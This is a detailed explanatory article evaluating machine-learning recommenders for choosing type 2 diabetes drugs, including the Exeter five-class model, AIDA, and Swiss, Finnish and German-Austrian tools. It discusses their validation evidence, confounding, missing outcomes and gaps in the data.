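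For a new patient, the model predicts HbA1c on each of the five drug classes and treats the class with the lowest value as optimal, however small the difference. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, give the example of a woman with an HbA1c of 65 mmol/mol and a BMI of 30. Her predicted HbA1c is slightly lower on GLP-1 receptor agonists than on the other classes, but the confidence intervals overlap with those for SGLT2 inhibitors and thiazolidinediones, so the model provides little basis for choosing among the three. Raising her BMI by half a point leaves the same classes at the top, which is reassuring because people's weight normally fluctuates by a kilogram or more.

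Narrow leads like hers are the norm. Dennis and colleagues treat 3 mmol/mol as the smallest clinically important difference, and one class led all the others by that much in only 23.6% of initiations. In 54.9%, either one class or a pair of classes was that far ahead of the rest. The model is therefore better at identifying weak options than at identifying a single best one.

### Comparing patients who did and did not get the top-ranked drug

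The researchers built the model on records from the south of England, London and the East Midlands, up to October 2018. They kept back records from the north and the West Midlands for the same years, and from every region for the following two years, to test the model on other regions and a later period.

Each patient's result on the drugs they didn't take is unknown, so the test compared pairs of similar patients. For example, one woman might start a GLP-1 receptor agonist, the class the model ranked first for her, which makes her treatment concordant with the model. A matching program then pairs her with a woman who has a similar starting HbA1c, age, BMI, number of previous drugs and other characteristics, but who started a class the model did not rank first for her, such as a DPP-4 inhibitor. The predicted benefit is the difference between the model's predictions for the two drugs, and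 the observed benefit is the difference between the two women's actual blood test results. Averaged over thousands of pairs, the two figures were very close.

| Records used | Matched pairs | Predicted benefit (mmol/mol) | Observed benefit (mmol/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development records | 15,089 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Other regions, same years | 12,373 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All regions, later years | 4,841 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

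The 95% confidence intervals for the observed gap were 4.9 to 5.7 and 4.3 to 5.6 mmol/mol in the two held-back sets. These figures come from measured blood results in patients not used to build the model, so they avoid the upward bias of judging a model by its own best predictions. This matters more than the modest share of the variation in final HbA1c that the model explains (R² of 0.28). In a crossover trial of three of the classes, the observed gap was smaller, at 1.9 mmol/mol.

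The matching could only use what general practitioners had recorded. If doctors tended to give the stronger drugs to patients who seemed more motivated, the concordant group would look better for that reason too. Testing on the held-back regions does little to rule this out, because doctors there trained in the same system and followed the same national guidance.

Only 15.2% of past initiations were of the drug class that the model ranked first, rising to 17.8% from 2019 onwards. The University of Exeter's press release *UK innovation to transform treatment for people with type 2 diabetes worldwide* (2025) presented the later figure as showing that only 18% of people had received the most effective drug for them. This treats a prediction as a fact about each patient. It could also lead readers to conclude that doctors were choosing badly, although picking among the five classes at random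 would match the model only 20% of the time. Doctors matched it less often than that mainly because they most often chose DPP-4 inhibitors, which accounted for 39% of the initiations used to build the model but were ranked first by the model in only 12 of 212,166 cases.

### Outcomes over five years

Dennis and colleagues also followed 42,977 concordant initiations and the same number of matched discordant ones for up to five years. They added heart disease, existing complications and blood pressure drugs to the matching criteria. The results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. Values below 1 favour the top-ranked class.

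The groups differed most clearly in glycaemic failure, meaning a confirmed HbA1c of 69 mmol/mol or more. Over five years it occurred in 34.7% of the concordant group and 46.3% of the discordant group (hazard ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.64). The discordant group reached 34.7% after two and a half years, so patients on the top-ranked class took about twice as long to reach the same proportion.

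| Outcome | Events, top-ranked class | Events, another class | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 448 | 443 | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.09) |
| Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death | 621 | 708 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) |
| Renal progression | 610 | 841 | 0.71 (0.64 to 0.79) |
| Microvascular complications | 747 | 896 | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.96) |

Renal progression means losing more than 40% of kidney function or reaching end-stage disease. Microvascular complications are protein in the urine or severe eye disease. The mortality result is compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 9% rise, so it does not show that following the model saves lives. The researchers had not expected a difference in mortality, because earlier trials found that lowering glucose takes more than five years to affect deaths.

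Five years was the maximum follow-up. The researchers stopped counting when a patient changed treatment, and the average follow-up was only 1.6 to 1.8 years, calculated by dividing the total observation time by the number of treatment initiations. Before adjustment, there were about 10 heart events per 1,000 patients a year in the discordant group and 8 in the concordant group. When the researchers excluded people with existing heart disease, they found no evidence that the concordant group had fewer heart events.

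### Personalised choice or simply stronger drugs

Any group taking more SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists would be expected to have a lower rate of heart and kidney damage, whether or not a model had chosen the drugs. These drugs protect the heart and kidneys in ways other than lowering glucose, and one or the other was top-ranked in 62.4% of initiations. Dennis and colleagues give this as the main likely explanation for the heart and kidney results. Many comparison patients also took DPP-4 inhibitors. *Rethinking the Diabetes–Cardiovascular Disease Continuum*, a 2025 review, reports that large trials found no heart protection from that class and that some drugs in it have been linked to more admissions for heart failure. The long-term results are therefore weak evidence for personalisation.

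The same imbalance accounts for only part of the HbA1c benefit. Almost no DPP-4 inhibitor initiations could be concordant, so nearly all of them were in the pool that supplied the comparison patients, and they made up roughly 46% of it. HbA1c fell by an average of 7.1 mmol/mol on DPP-4 inhibitors and about 12.0 mmol/mol on the other four classes combined. If 46% of the comparison patients took a drug that lowered HbA1c by 4.9 mmol/mol less, the concordant group would come out more than 2 mmol/mol ahead even if the model had assigned the other four classes at random. That is about two fifths of the observed 5.3 mmol/mol benefit. The estimate is rough because matching may have changed the mix of drugs, and because patients on the four stronger classes started with HbA1c nearly 2 mmol/mol higher, which left more room for it to fall.

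A fairer comparison for the model would be a rule that gives everyone the same strong drug class. Across the development records, HbA1c fell by an average of about 10.1 mmol/mol, compared with 11.8 on SGLT2 inhibitors and 12.4 on sulfonylureas. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that giving everyone an SGLT2 inhibitor would have improved the average fall by 1.7, and giving everyone a sulfonylurea by 2.3. That is around 40% to 55% of the 4.3 the researchers estimated for following their model throughout. The raw averages overstate the benefit of sulfonylureas, since 79% of the people who started one had tried only one drug class before, compared with 22% for SGLT2 inhibitors. The 4.3 estimate is probably too high as well, because it comes from the model's own predictions.

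A slightly more sophisticated rule imitates the model even better. The model's choices differ greatly between men and women. The table below shows how often each drug class ranked first.

| Top-ranked class | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | 71.9% | 9.3% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| Sulfonylureas | 4.2% | 42.2% |
| Thiazolidinediones | 12.9% | 8.2% |

A doctor who gave every woman a GLP-1 receptor agonist and every man an SGLT2 inhibitor would agree with the model's first choice 52% of the time, more than three times as often as past prescribers did. Every patient would also get a drug from a class that protects the heart and kidneys. Dennis and colleagues cite some support for the difference between the sexes from outside these records. In trial data, liraglutide, a GLP-1 receptor agonist, worked better in women, possibly because the same dose produces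 a higher concentration in their blood.

There is good evidence that the model does more than separate strong classes from weak ones. The researchers used all the held-back records to compare the classes in ten pairs, six of which did not involve DPP-4 inhibitors. For each pair, they divided patients into ten groups by the predicted gap between the two drugs and checked the actual gap in each group, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The actual gap changed across the groups broadly as the model predicted. It would have been the same in all ten groups if one drug in a pair were better by the same amount for everyone.

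These comparisons show that the model can distinguish patients who respond better to different drugs, but not how much further it would lower HbA1c, in mmol/mol, than a simple rule would. The main published estimate of benefit compares the model with past prescribing, which is easier to beat. Another 2026 study, *GLP-1 receptor agonists or SGLT2-inhibitors?*, used a stricter design to test a different algorithm. It included only patients who started one of those two strong classes, and compared the two separately in the patients for whom the algorithm favoured each one. A personalised benefit should appear in both groups, whereas if one drug were better for everybody, following the algorithm would appear to help one group and harm the other.

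### What a ranking by HbA1c leaves out

The model ranked sulfonylureas first for 42.2% of initiations in men, more than any other class. They lower glucose well over 12 months, and the model ranks drugs only on that outcome, so the hypoglycaemia and weight gain they cause do not lower their rank. *Current treatment for diabetes*, a 2025 review, advises doctors to avoid them in general because of the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, especially in people with chronic kidney disease. It adds that they may exhaust the insulin-producing cells sooner and so make patients need insulin earlier, an effect that a one-year prediction would miss.

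The model's ranking doesn't account for the size of the difference between drugs, so a sulfonylurea can rank above an SGLT2 inhibitor for lowering HbA1c by just 1 mmol/mol (0.09 percentage points) more. No patient would notice that difference, and laboratories would struggle to measure it reliably in one person. A doctor who relied on the ranking alone would give up the SGLT2 inhibitor's protection of the heart and kidneys for a negligible improvement in HbA1c.

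Dennis and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that doctors should always weigh the predictions alongside heart and kidney benefits, side effects, cost and availability, and may reasonably put those benefits ahead of glucose when choosing the first drug after metformin. Users can also remove any drug class that is unsuitable, unaffordable or already tried, and the tool ranks the rest. A careful doctor would use the tool this way, but this means the software handles the part of the decision that is easiest to quantify and leaves the doctor to judge whether 2 mmol/mol is worth a higher risk of hypoglycaemia.

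The paper also calls the model "safe", but its results do not support this. Its long-term analysis included deaths and complications but not hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis, fractures or weight gain, which are the harms most likely to differ between the five drug classes.

The model also leaves out whether patients can tolerate the drug. The 12-month HbA1c results used to build it came only from patients who were still taking the drug and had not added or stopped another, so its predictions describe people who stay on treatment. Cardoso, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating prediction of short‐term tolerability of five type 2 diabetes drug classes*, found that 14.3% of 182,194 new courses of treatment in the same database ended within three months. The rate ranged from 12.8% for DPP-4 inhibitors to 19.6% for thiazolidinediones. By 12 months, between 23.2% and 34.8% of patients had stopped,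 depending on the class.

The same Exeter group tried to predict who would stop taking their drug, using routine features and a flexible machine learning method, but the model performed poorly. In 61% of pairs of one patient who stopped and one who continued, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who stopped, compared with 50% for guessing. Even 61% may be too high, because the researchers tested the model on its training data. The strongest predictor was having previously stopped metformin within three months, but this made people more likely to stop any of the five classes, so it gave little help in choosing between them. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that prescribers should consider each drug's known side effects instead of a personalised forecast of tolerability. That advice is sensible, but it leaves a doctor using the HbA1c ranking with only an average estimate of harm to weigh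 against a personal estimate of benefit.

The ranking leaves out cost as well. Andrew Hattersley, one of the model's developers, said in the University of Exeter press release that clinics could adopt it immediately and "at no additional cost", because it relies on routine tests. This is true of the calculation itself, but Mori and colleagues, who include two of the model's developers, acknowledge that recommending newer drugs so often could raise spending. They point out that two or more drug classes had similar predictions in 76.4% of initiations, which often leaves room for a cheaper choice. A 2025 commentary for British primary care on Diabetes on the Net notes that clinics would need to add ALT to the blood tests for diabetes reviews. It also warns that the tool will often suggest GLP-1 receptor agonists for women who would not qualify under NICE guidance, so doctors would have to document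 their reasons carefully. The commentary is otherwise favourable and recommends the model as a support for new and experienced prescribers.

### Accuracy in different ethnic groups

Most of the patients in the development records were white, and ethnicity cannot change how the five-drug model ranks the drug classes. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an older, simpler tool by the same group, which uses five features to choose between SGLT2 and DPP-4 inhibitors. In *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies* (2026), Güdemann, Young and colleagues tested this tool on 145,556 treatment initiations from a database almost entirely separate from the one used to build it.

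The researchers first checked whether predicted HbA1c after six months was right on average for each drug in each ethnic group. If it was not, they tried shifting all the predictions for that drug by a constant, then stretching or compressing them as well. They kept the more complicated correction only if it fitted significantly better. A constant shift was enough in every case.

| Ethnic group | Initiations | Extra fall on DPP-4 inhibitors beyond the prediction (mmol/mol) | Average SGLT2 advantage after correction (mmol/mol) | Patients predicted to do better on DPP-4 by 3 mmol/mol or more |
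|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 114,287 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 6.6% |
| South Asian | 20,969 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 8.5% |
| Black | 6,663 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 13.4% |
| Mixed or other | 3,637 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.5% |

The original tool had underestimated the effect of DPP-4 inhibitors in every group, most of all in Black patients. Its predictions for SGLT2 inhibitors needed correction only in white patients, whose HbA1c fell by 0.9 mmol/mol more than predicted. Without the correction, the tool would have predicted that SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c in Black patients by an average of about 3.6 mmol/mol more than DPP-4 inhibitors, when the real difference was 0.6. That error is as large as the 3 mmol/mol difference that the developers consider clinically important.

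After correction, predicted and observed differences agreed fairly well in all four groups. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, since the researchers set the averages and checked the results on the same patients. Stronger evidence is that the tool still sorted patients correctly within each group without any change to how age, BMI or kidney function affected the result. Among patients it predicted would do at least 3 mmol/mol better on a DPP-4 inhibitor, the observed advantage ranged from 4.2 to 5.9 mmol/mol across the four groups. HbA1c barely fell on SGLT2 inhibitors among white patients in this subgroup (0.7 mmol/mol). The estimates were least certain in the two smallest groups, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.4 to 8.0 for Black patients and from 1.3 to 10.4 for the mixed or other group.

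The results for HbA1c and weight conflicted. SGLT2 inhibitors led to more weight loss in every subgroup, including the people whose glucose they barely changed. Those people were also more likely to stop taking the drugs, and this pattern was clearest in the white group.

Güdemann and colleagues have not yet repeated this exercise for the five-drug model, and say they will need more data to do so. Until then, a reason for caution is that the model cannot raise its estimate of how well DPP-4 inhibitors work when a patient is Black or South Asian. This may do little harm while three or four other classes outrank DPP-4 inhibitors anyway. The harm would grow if cost, side effects or previous treatment reduced the choice to a DPP-4 inhibitor and one other drug.

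### Gaps in the records and the arrival of new drugs

The model most often recommends GLP-1 receptor agonists, the drug class for which it had the least data. They accounted for only 4,275 of the 100,107 treatment initiations used to develop the model, 1,901 of them in women. From the data on those women, the model learned to rank the class first in 58,765 initiations across the whole dataset. Because the patients who received these drugs were unusually heavy, predictions for slimmer women rely on comparatively few cases. Dennis and colleagues also could not obtain suitable trial data on GLP-1 receptor agonists, although they had it for the other four classes.

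The study left out people aged 80 or over because too few of them had usable results. The commentary on Diabetes on the Net advises doctors to rely on their own judgement for this group. A bad recommendation is particularly dangerous for these patients, since hypoglycaemia can cause a frail person to fall and break a hip. The lack of data on whether patients took their medicine also meant that the researchers had to adjust the model's averages before testing it on trial patients. The drugs lowered HbA1c more in trials, probably because trial patients tend to follow instructions. The researchers recommend checking the averages again in any new country or health system.

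The model's most serious gap is that it excludes semaglutide and also tirzepatide, which had no UK licence during the study period. Its GLP-1 class consists of liraglutide, dulaglutide and weekly exenatide. The developers expect the existing predictions to hold for semaglutide tablets, which are about as strong as these older drugs. They accept that the model will probably need recalibrating for injected semaglutide and tirzepatide, which are much stronger. In July 2026, Mori and colleagues still described the model as excluding semaglutide.

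They also report a trial that compared semaglutide with the SGLT2 inhibitor dapagliflozin in 239 people with type 2 diabetes, divided into those with a severe lack of insulin and those with severe resistance to it. After six months, HbA1c was 8.6 mmol/mol lower on semaglutide than on dapagliflozin in the insulin-deficient group and 7.8 mmol/mol lower in the insulin-resistant group. Both differences are more than twice the 3 mmol/mol threshold, though the patients had fairly mild diabetes, with average starting values below 58 mmol/mol, so the gap may differ in other patients. If a similar gap held for ordinary English patients, many of the men for whom the model now favours an SGLT2 inhibitor or a sulfonylurea would do better on semaglutide.

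Guidelines have also changed since the records were made. Because NICE now starts most people on an SGLT2 inhibitor alongside metformin, the patient is usually already taking one of the model's five drug classes when a doctor considers using the model. The model has no prediction for injected semaglutide, which NICE chose for people with arterial disease. According to Diabetes on the Net's guide to the update, it was the only option that gave enough protection, glucose lowering and weight loss at an acceptable cost. For people with no related illness, NICE's next step is a DPP-4 inhibitor, the class that the model almost never puts first. A doctor in England who opens the calculator at this point will therefore usually see a different drug ranked first from the one the guideline recommends, though NICE, unlike the model, takes side effects and price into account.

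The records contain few patients in this position. In the study by Güdemann and colleagues, only 2.7% of people who started a DPP-4 inhibitor between 2013 and 2020 were already taking an SGLT2 inhibitor. The five-drug model accounts for how many other diabetes drugs a patient takes, but not which ones, so it cannot reflect any difference in how a sulfonylurea or DPP-4 inhibitor works when added to an SGLT2 inhibitor.

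Recalibration can correct the estimate of a drug's average effect, but it cannot show which patients respond best to a drug missing from the data. That requires records from thousands of people who have started the new drug, stayed on it for months and had another blood test. Dennis and colleagues say their priority is to add the newer drugs once there are enough individual records. A model built this way will always lag several years behind prescribing, which matters most when a new drug is much better than the old ones.

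## Other recommenders trained on patient records

The Exeter model ranks drug classes by one outcome, and the doctor chooses the dose. Other research groups have built software that recommends exact doses, starts from treatment guidelines, or weighs several outcomes. Their evidence is mostly weaker, because they studied fewer patients or estimated the benefit from the software's own predictions.

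### AIDA: the smallest change that reaches the target

Researchers in Singapore have developed two of these systems. *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combined a learned ranking of treatments with fixed safety rules. For example, the software never raises the metformin dose when the kidneys' filtration rate is below 45 mL/min, and it stops the drug below 30. *Diabetes medication recommendation system using patient similarity analytics* (2022) describes a system that finds past patients similar to the current one and suggests what their doctors prescribed. Its developers judged it by how closely its suggestions matched the actual prescriptions, so software that copied every doctor exactly would score perfectly without improving care.

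The most ambitious of the Singapore systems is AIDA, the AI Drug mix and dose Advisor. Nambiar, Bee and colleagues built it from the records of 107,854 patients and describe it in *A drug mix and dose decision algorithm for individualized type 2 diabetes* (2024). A*STAR Research's *A clinician's co-pilot for diabetes treatment* (2025) outlines its predict-then-optimise method. AIDA takes the patient's age, weight, test results, medical history and past prescriptions, and lists the combinations of drugs and doses the patient could move to. It then uses guideline rules to filter the list and rank the remaining options by feasibility. Finally, it searches for the smallest change predicted to bring the patient's HbA1c to their individual target.

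In a hypothetical case, a man taking a low dose of metformin has an HbA1c of 8.1% and a target of 7.0%. The model predicts 7.4% if he doubles the metformin, 6.9% if he adds an SGLT2 inhibitor, and 6.2% if he adds both an SGLT2 inhibitor and a GLP-1 receptor agonist. AIDA would add only the SGLT2 inhibitor because that is enough to meet the target, whereas a tool that only minimized HbA1c would add both drugs. If his kidneys were failing, the rules would remove the higher metformin dose before the search began.

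The team tested AIDA on three sets of records that were not used to train it: an internal set, an external set and one from a different period. Using a model, they estimated that its recommendations would lower HbA1c by an average of 0.40 to 0.68 percentage points (about 4 to 7 mmol/mol) more than standard care. Nobody observed these gains, because the patients had already received the treatments their doctors chose.

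The p-value below 0.0001 means that chance variation between patients is unlikely to explain the predicted gain, but in a sample this large, a small systematic error in the predictions could produce an equally low p-value. The estimate may also be too high because treatments were chosen by their predicted results. A*STAR, the Singaporean agency behind the project, describes AIDA in its *I²R Research Highlights* as "reducing" HbA1c by 0.40 to 0.68%, although these reductions were estimated rather than observed.

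Three endocrinologists also reviewed AIDA's recommendations for 60 varied cases and rated most of them reasonable and precise. This is evidence that AIDA does not routinely produce nonsense, but it does not rule out occasional dangerous advice. Even if none of the 60 recommendations had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous advice could be as high as 5%. In March 2025 A*STAR Research wrote that the team was expanding its clinical evaluations, but gave no results. There does not appear to be a published trial in which doctors used AIDA's advice to treat patients.

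### A Swiss model that starts from the guidelines

AIDA's guideline rules limit what it can recommend. A Swiss model starts from guidelines and learns when to depart from them. *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Metadvice and the University of Bern, began with 6,715 records from a specialist diabetes clinic. Only 533 patients, with 853 courses of treatment among them, met the entry criteria, which included weight and HbA1c measurements at the start and end of a treatment.

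The researchers wrote European and American guidelines as a decision tree that chooses among 38 drug combinations. They trained a small neural network on invented patients until it matched the tree more than 85% of the time, then retrained it on the results of 597 real courses of treatment. A course counted as a success if HbA1c fell by at least 0.3 percentage points and, in patients with a BMI of 28 or more, weight did not rise. The network has 5,219 adjustable parameters, nearly nine for each real course, so it could not have learned diabetes treatment from those courses alone. Retraining reduced its agreement with the guidelines from 85% to 67% and raised its score for forecasting success from 53% to 62%.

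Some patients had also worn glucose sensors. The researchers fitted equations to at least a week of readings and gave the network four numbers for each patient, including how fast the body clears insulin and how much it still makes. These numbers could be valuable because two people with the same HbA1c may differ greatly in how much insulin they produce. But the sensors measure only glucose, so the insulin figures are inferences from the equations.

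The researchers set aside 256 courses for testing and looked at how patients fared when their actual treatment happened to match the guidelines or the model's recommendations.

| Courses in the test set | Met both goals | Met HbA1c goal | Met weight goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All courses | 131 of 256 (51%) | | |
| Matched the guidelines | 20 of 37 (54%) | 27 of 37 (73%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Matched the model without sensor data | 21 of 36 (58%) | | |
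| Matched the model with sensor data | 22 of 34 (65%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |

The difference between 54% and 65% is about four courses of treatment, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.48). All of the advantage came from weight, as slightly fewer of the model's matches met the HbA1c goal. The apparent benefit of the sensors is even less certain, because only 32 of the 256 test courses had any sensor data. For the rest, the network used only the other facts. If sensor data were equally common among the 34 matches, only about four would have had any.

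Two features of the test could also have inflated the model's results. First, the researchers split the data by treatment course rather than by patient, so the network may have been trained on one of a patient's courses and tested on another. They did this because splitting such a small group by patient would have left the two sets with different mixes of weight and kidney disease. Second, patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation started with a higher HbA1c than the others (8.5% compared with 7.6%). A high starting value tends to fall anyway, which makes a drop of 0.3 points easier to achieve, although Lozhkina and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the matched patients were not easier cases.

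The researchers also checked the model's departures from the guidelines against groups of similar past patients. In 39 of the 69 cases they could test, the similar patients had done significantly better on the model's choice. The most common departure was to stop insulin and keep the GLP-1 receptor agonist. Confounding by indication is most likely here, because doctors tend to keep patients on insulin when other drugs have failed. The researchers checked that the groups had broadly similar HbA1c and BMI, but patients who managed without insulin may still have had milder disease.

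Twelve general practitioners and twelve endocrinologists then reviewed 18 patients for whom the model disagreed with the guidelines. This is a harder test than AIDA's review because it left out the easy cases. For six patients, the model recommended replacing a GLP-1 receptor agonist with an SGLT2 inhibitor while continuing insulin. The doctors were sceptical, citing cost and side effects, and most of the general practitioners preferred to keep the GLP-1 drug and cautiously stop the insulin. For another seven patients, the model suggested replacing insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. The doctors found this useful but wanted to reduce the insulin gradually.

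The last five patients, whose HbA1c averaged 8.3%, are the most worrying. The guidelines advised reducing their insulin, while the model advised stopping it. General practitioners thought stopping insulin would be appropriate only in palliative care, and specialists said HbA1c was too high to consider it. A statistical comparison with past patients had supported advice that both groups of doctors resisted on clinical grounds. Lozhkina and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors did not routinely follow the model. They propose first running it on current patients without influencing their care, then testing it in randomised studies.

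### How the weights can change the drug

Unlike the Swiss model, which counts a treatment as a success only if it meets both goals, a Finnish framework allows a gain on one outcome to make up for a loss on another. Ihalapathirana, Lavikainen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Glycemic Control*, used records from North Karelia to choose between SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors. Their model predicts HbA1c, BMI, and LDL and HDL cholesterol after 12 months on each drug. Lower values are better for all of these except HDL.

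The example of an invented patient shows how much depends on the method of combining the four. The predictions in the table stay fixed while the weights change.

| Outcome | On an SGLT2 inhibitor | On a DPP-4 inhibitor | Better drug | Weight if glucose matters most | Weight if BMI matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (mmol/mol) | 58 | 56 | DPP-4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BMI | 31.0 | 32.2 | SGLT2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
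| LDL (mmol/L) | 2.3 | 2.5 | SGLT2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| HDL (mmol/L) | 1.2 | 1.3 | DPP-4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If glucose is ranked first, the DPP-4 inhibitor scores 0.7 and the SGLT2 inhibitor 0.3. If BMI is ranked first, the scores are reversed. A simple vote ties, with two outcomes favoring each drug, and the Finnish rule breaks ties by HbA1c, so the patient would get the DPP-4 inhibitor. All three calculations are correct, but they weigh the outcomes differently. The patient might have a firm view about which outcome matters most, but the software would need a way to collect it.

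The same thing happened with real patients. Among the 101 people in the test set, simple voting recommended an SGLT2 inhibitor for 64, while a weighted score recommended it for 42. At least 22 people would therefore have received a different drug depending on the method, even though the predictions were the same.

Ihalapathirana and colleagues derived the weights in that score from how heavily the prediction model relied on certain baseline features, rather than from patients or doctors. That reliance has no obvious connection to how much an outcome matters to someone's health. They also set the cut-off between the drugs at the average score of the whole group, so the same patient can get a different recommendation if the other people in the dataset change. The weighted score performed poorly in the evaluation, and the researchers preferred the vote. However, voting counts a trivial difference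 in HDL as much as a large one in HbA1c.

Neither method includes hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis, heart failure or kidney decline, so no choice of weights can protect a patient from them.

Ihalapathirana and colleagues present it as an advantage that the model predicted improvement in more patients than actually improved. Under the voting rule, the model predicted that BMI would fall in 28 of the patients who had taken the recommended drug, but it fell in only 19. For HbA1c, the figures were 26 and 21. The gap is prediction error, not a benefit of following the model's advice, because these patients had already taken the drug it recommended. Gains that exist only in a model's predictions, like AIDA's, therefore need checking against what happens to patients.

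A recommender designed around one outcome can also steer patients away from a drug with other benefits. The algorithm in *GLP-1 receptor agonists or SGLT2-inhibitors?* is designed to delay non-fatal artery disease, including heart attacks, strokes and angina. Its developers used records of 3,980 people from clinics in Germany and Austria, and narrowed the inputs to BMI, kidney function and previous artery disease. It tends to recommend GLP-1 receptor agonists to people with weaker kidneys. The developers call this surprising, since SGLT2 inhibitors are an established treatment for kidney disease, but the algorithm does not count kidney outcomes.

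Following the algorithm did not clearly reduce arterial events either. Among the 1,592 people held out for testing, the hazard ratio for those who had taken the recommended drug, compared with those who had not, was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.21), which is compatible with anything from 36% fewer events to 21% more. The hazard ratio was below 1 both where the algorithm favoured GLP-1 receptor agonists (0.81) and where it favoured SGLT2 inhibitors (0.88), but both confidence intervals were wide. Half of the patients were followed for 9.2 months or less, so the study could have missed a benefit that takes years to appear.

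### Machine learning against ordinary regression

Developers often suggest that a more complex model or a larger dataset would personalise treatment better. Garg, Kitchen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex models help in *Predictors of Glycemic Response to Sulfonylurea Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes*, using data on 7,557 people in Scotland who started a sulfonylurea. They compared linear regression with five machine learning methods, including a neural network and several that combine many decision trees. All six used the same routine data to predict the change in HbA1c after about a year, and the researchers tested them on the 30% of patients not used for training.

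Linear regression explained 43.4% of the variation. The machine learning methods explained between 42.4% and 44.5%, and none was significantly better. The typical error was about 14 mmol/mol, almost as large as the average fall of 15.4. Predicting the average fall for everybody would have given an error of about 18, so using each patient's information reduced the error by less than a quarter. The methods were also about equally good at predicting who would get below 58 mmol/mol. Given one patient who reached that level and one who did not, logistic regression ranked them correctly 70% of the time and the best machine learning method 71%.

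Even these figures overstate how informative the routine facts are. Most of the predictive power came from starting HbA1c, partly because unusually high readings tend to be lower next time whatever the treatment. When Garg and colleagues removed its contribution, the best model explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. Two of the more elaborate methods explained 1% and 2%, less than linear regression did.

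Everyone in this study took a sulfonylurea, so it tested predictions of the outcome on one drug but not of the difference between drugs, which matters when choosing one. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* (2023) examined that difference directly, using trials with 1,428 participants to train two models to choose between SGLT2 and DPP-4 inhibitors. One was a penalised regression and the other a causal forest, a machine learning method designed to find groups of patients who respond differently. The forest predicted that 98.6% of trial participants would do better on an SGLT2 inhibitor, compared with 81.7% for the regression. In 18,741 patients from British general practice, the regression's predicted differences matched the observed ones well, and the forest's less well.

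Logistic regression also beat three machine learning methods in *Predicting responsiveness to GLP-1 pathway drugs using real-world data* (2024), which used the records of 7,856 American patients taking GLP-1 receptor agonists or DPP-4 inhibitors.

The Finnish study shows one reason a more flexible model might be useful. A penalised regression predicted the four outcomes slightly better than the tree-based model that the researchers chose (R² of 0.46 compared with 0.44), but it recommended an SGLT2 inhibitor to every patient. A regression without interactions between drug and patient characteristics must recommend the same drug to everyone. The tree-based model could recommend different drugs to different patients, which is necessary for personalisation but does not prove that the recommendations are correct. The Exeter group got similar flexibility by adding interactions to a regression.

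Larger datasets make estimates for unusual patients less erratic and are essential for studying rare harms and new drugs. But they cannot reveal why two people respond differently if the records leave out the factor responsible. Garg and colleagues had blood tests for one such factor, C-peptide, in 2,361 patients. The pancreas releases C-peptide along with insulin, and patients with higher levels had larger falls in HbA1c, as expected with a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin. One well-chosen test may therefore add more than a more complex algorithm, although the researchers did not test whether C-peptide would improve the choice between drugs. The Swiss sensor measurements might help for the same reason, but they came from far too few patients to judge.

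Another recommender, CURATE.AI, fits a curve to one patient's own doses and results and uses it to suggest that patient's next dose. This avoids relying on data from other patients, who may respond differently, but each patient must first supply enough measurements. In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (2026), only three patients got as far as receiving recommendations, and one of them was being treated for high blood pressure.

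### How the four recommenders compare

| System | Population | Outcome it optimises | Safety constraints | Strongest validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 107,854 patients in Singapore | HbA1c, relative to a personal target | Guideline rules filter drugs and doses, including for kidney function | Gains computed by a model on internal, external and different-period records |
| Swiss model | 533 patients at a specialist clinic | HbA1c and weight together | Starts from guidelines but can depart from them | Observed results in 34 matching courses from the same clinic |
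| Finnish framework | Patients in one region, 101 of them in the test set | HbA1c, BMI, LDL and HDL | None when choosing between the two drugs | Observed results in small matching and non-matching groups from the same region |
| German and Austrian algorithm | 3,980 patients at diabetes clinics | Time to non-fatal artery disease | None when choosing between the two drugs | Adjusted comparison in 1,592 patients from the same registry |

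AIDA has the largest population and the most detailed safety rules, but its main reported benefit is based on the weakest kind of evidence in the table. The German and Austrian algorithm went through the most demanding test and showed no clear benefit. The other two were tested on too few patients to show whether they help. A useful next step for AIDA would be to do what the Exeter group did and compare measured HbA1c between patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment and those who did not. This is harder for a tool that recommends exact doses, because far fewer past patients will have received exactly what it would have recommended.

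## Predictions checked in randomised drug trials

Doctors' reasons for choosing a drug can bias a comparison between past patients who took the recommended drug and those who did not. In a randomised trial, drugs are assigned at random, so severity, motivation and wealth differ between the groups only by chance, whether or not anyone recorded them. Researchers can test a new model on an old trial by running the model on each participant's details at entry and checking whether the predicted differences between the drugs match the measured ones.

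In a parallel-arm trial, each participant takes one drug, so the trial measures a difference between groups. In a crossover trial, each participant takes every drug, in random order. If a man's HbA1c is 57 mmol/mol after one drug and 61 after another, the difference of 4 is the closest anyone can come to observing his individual treatment effect.

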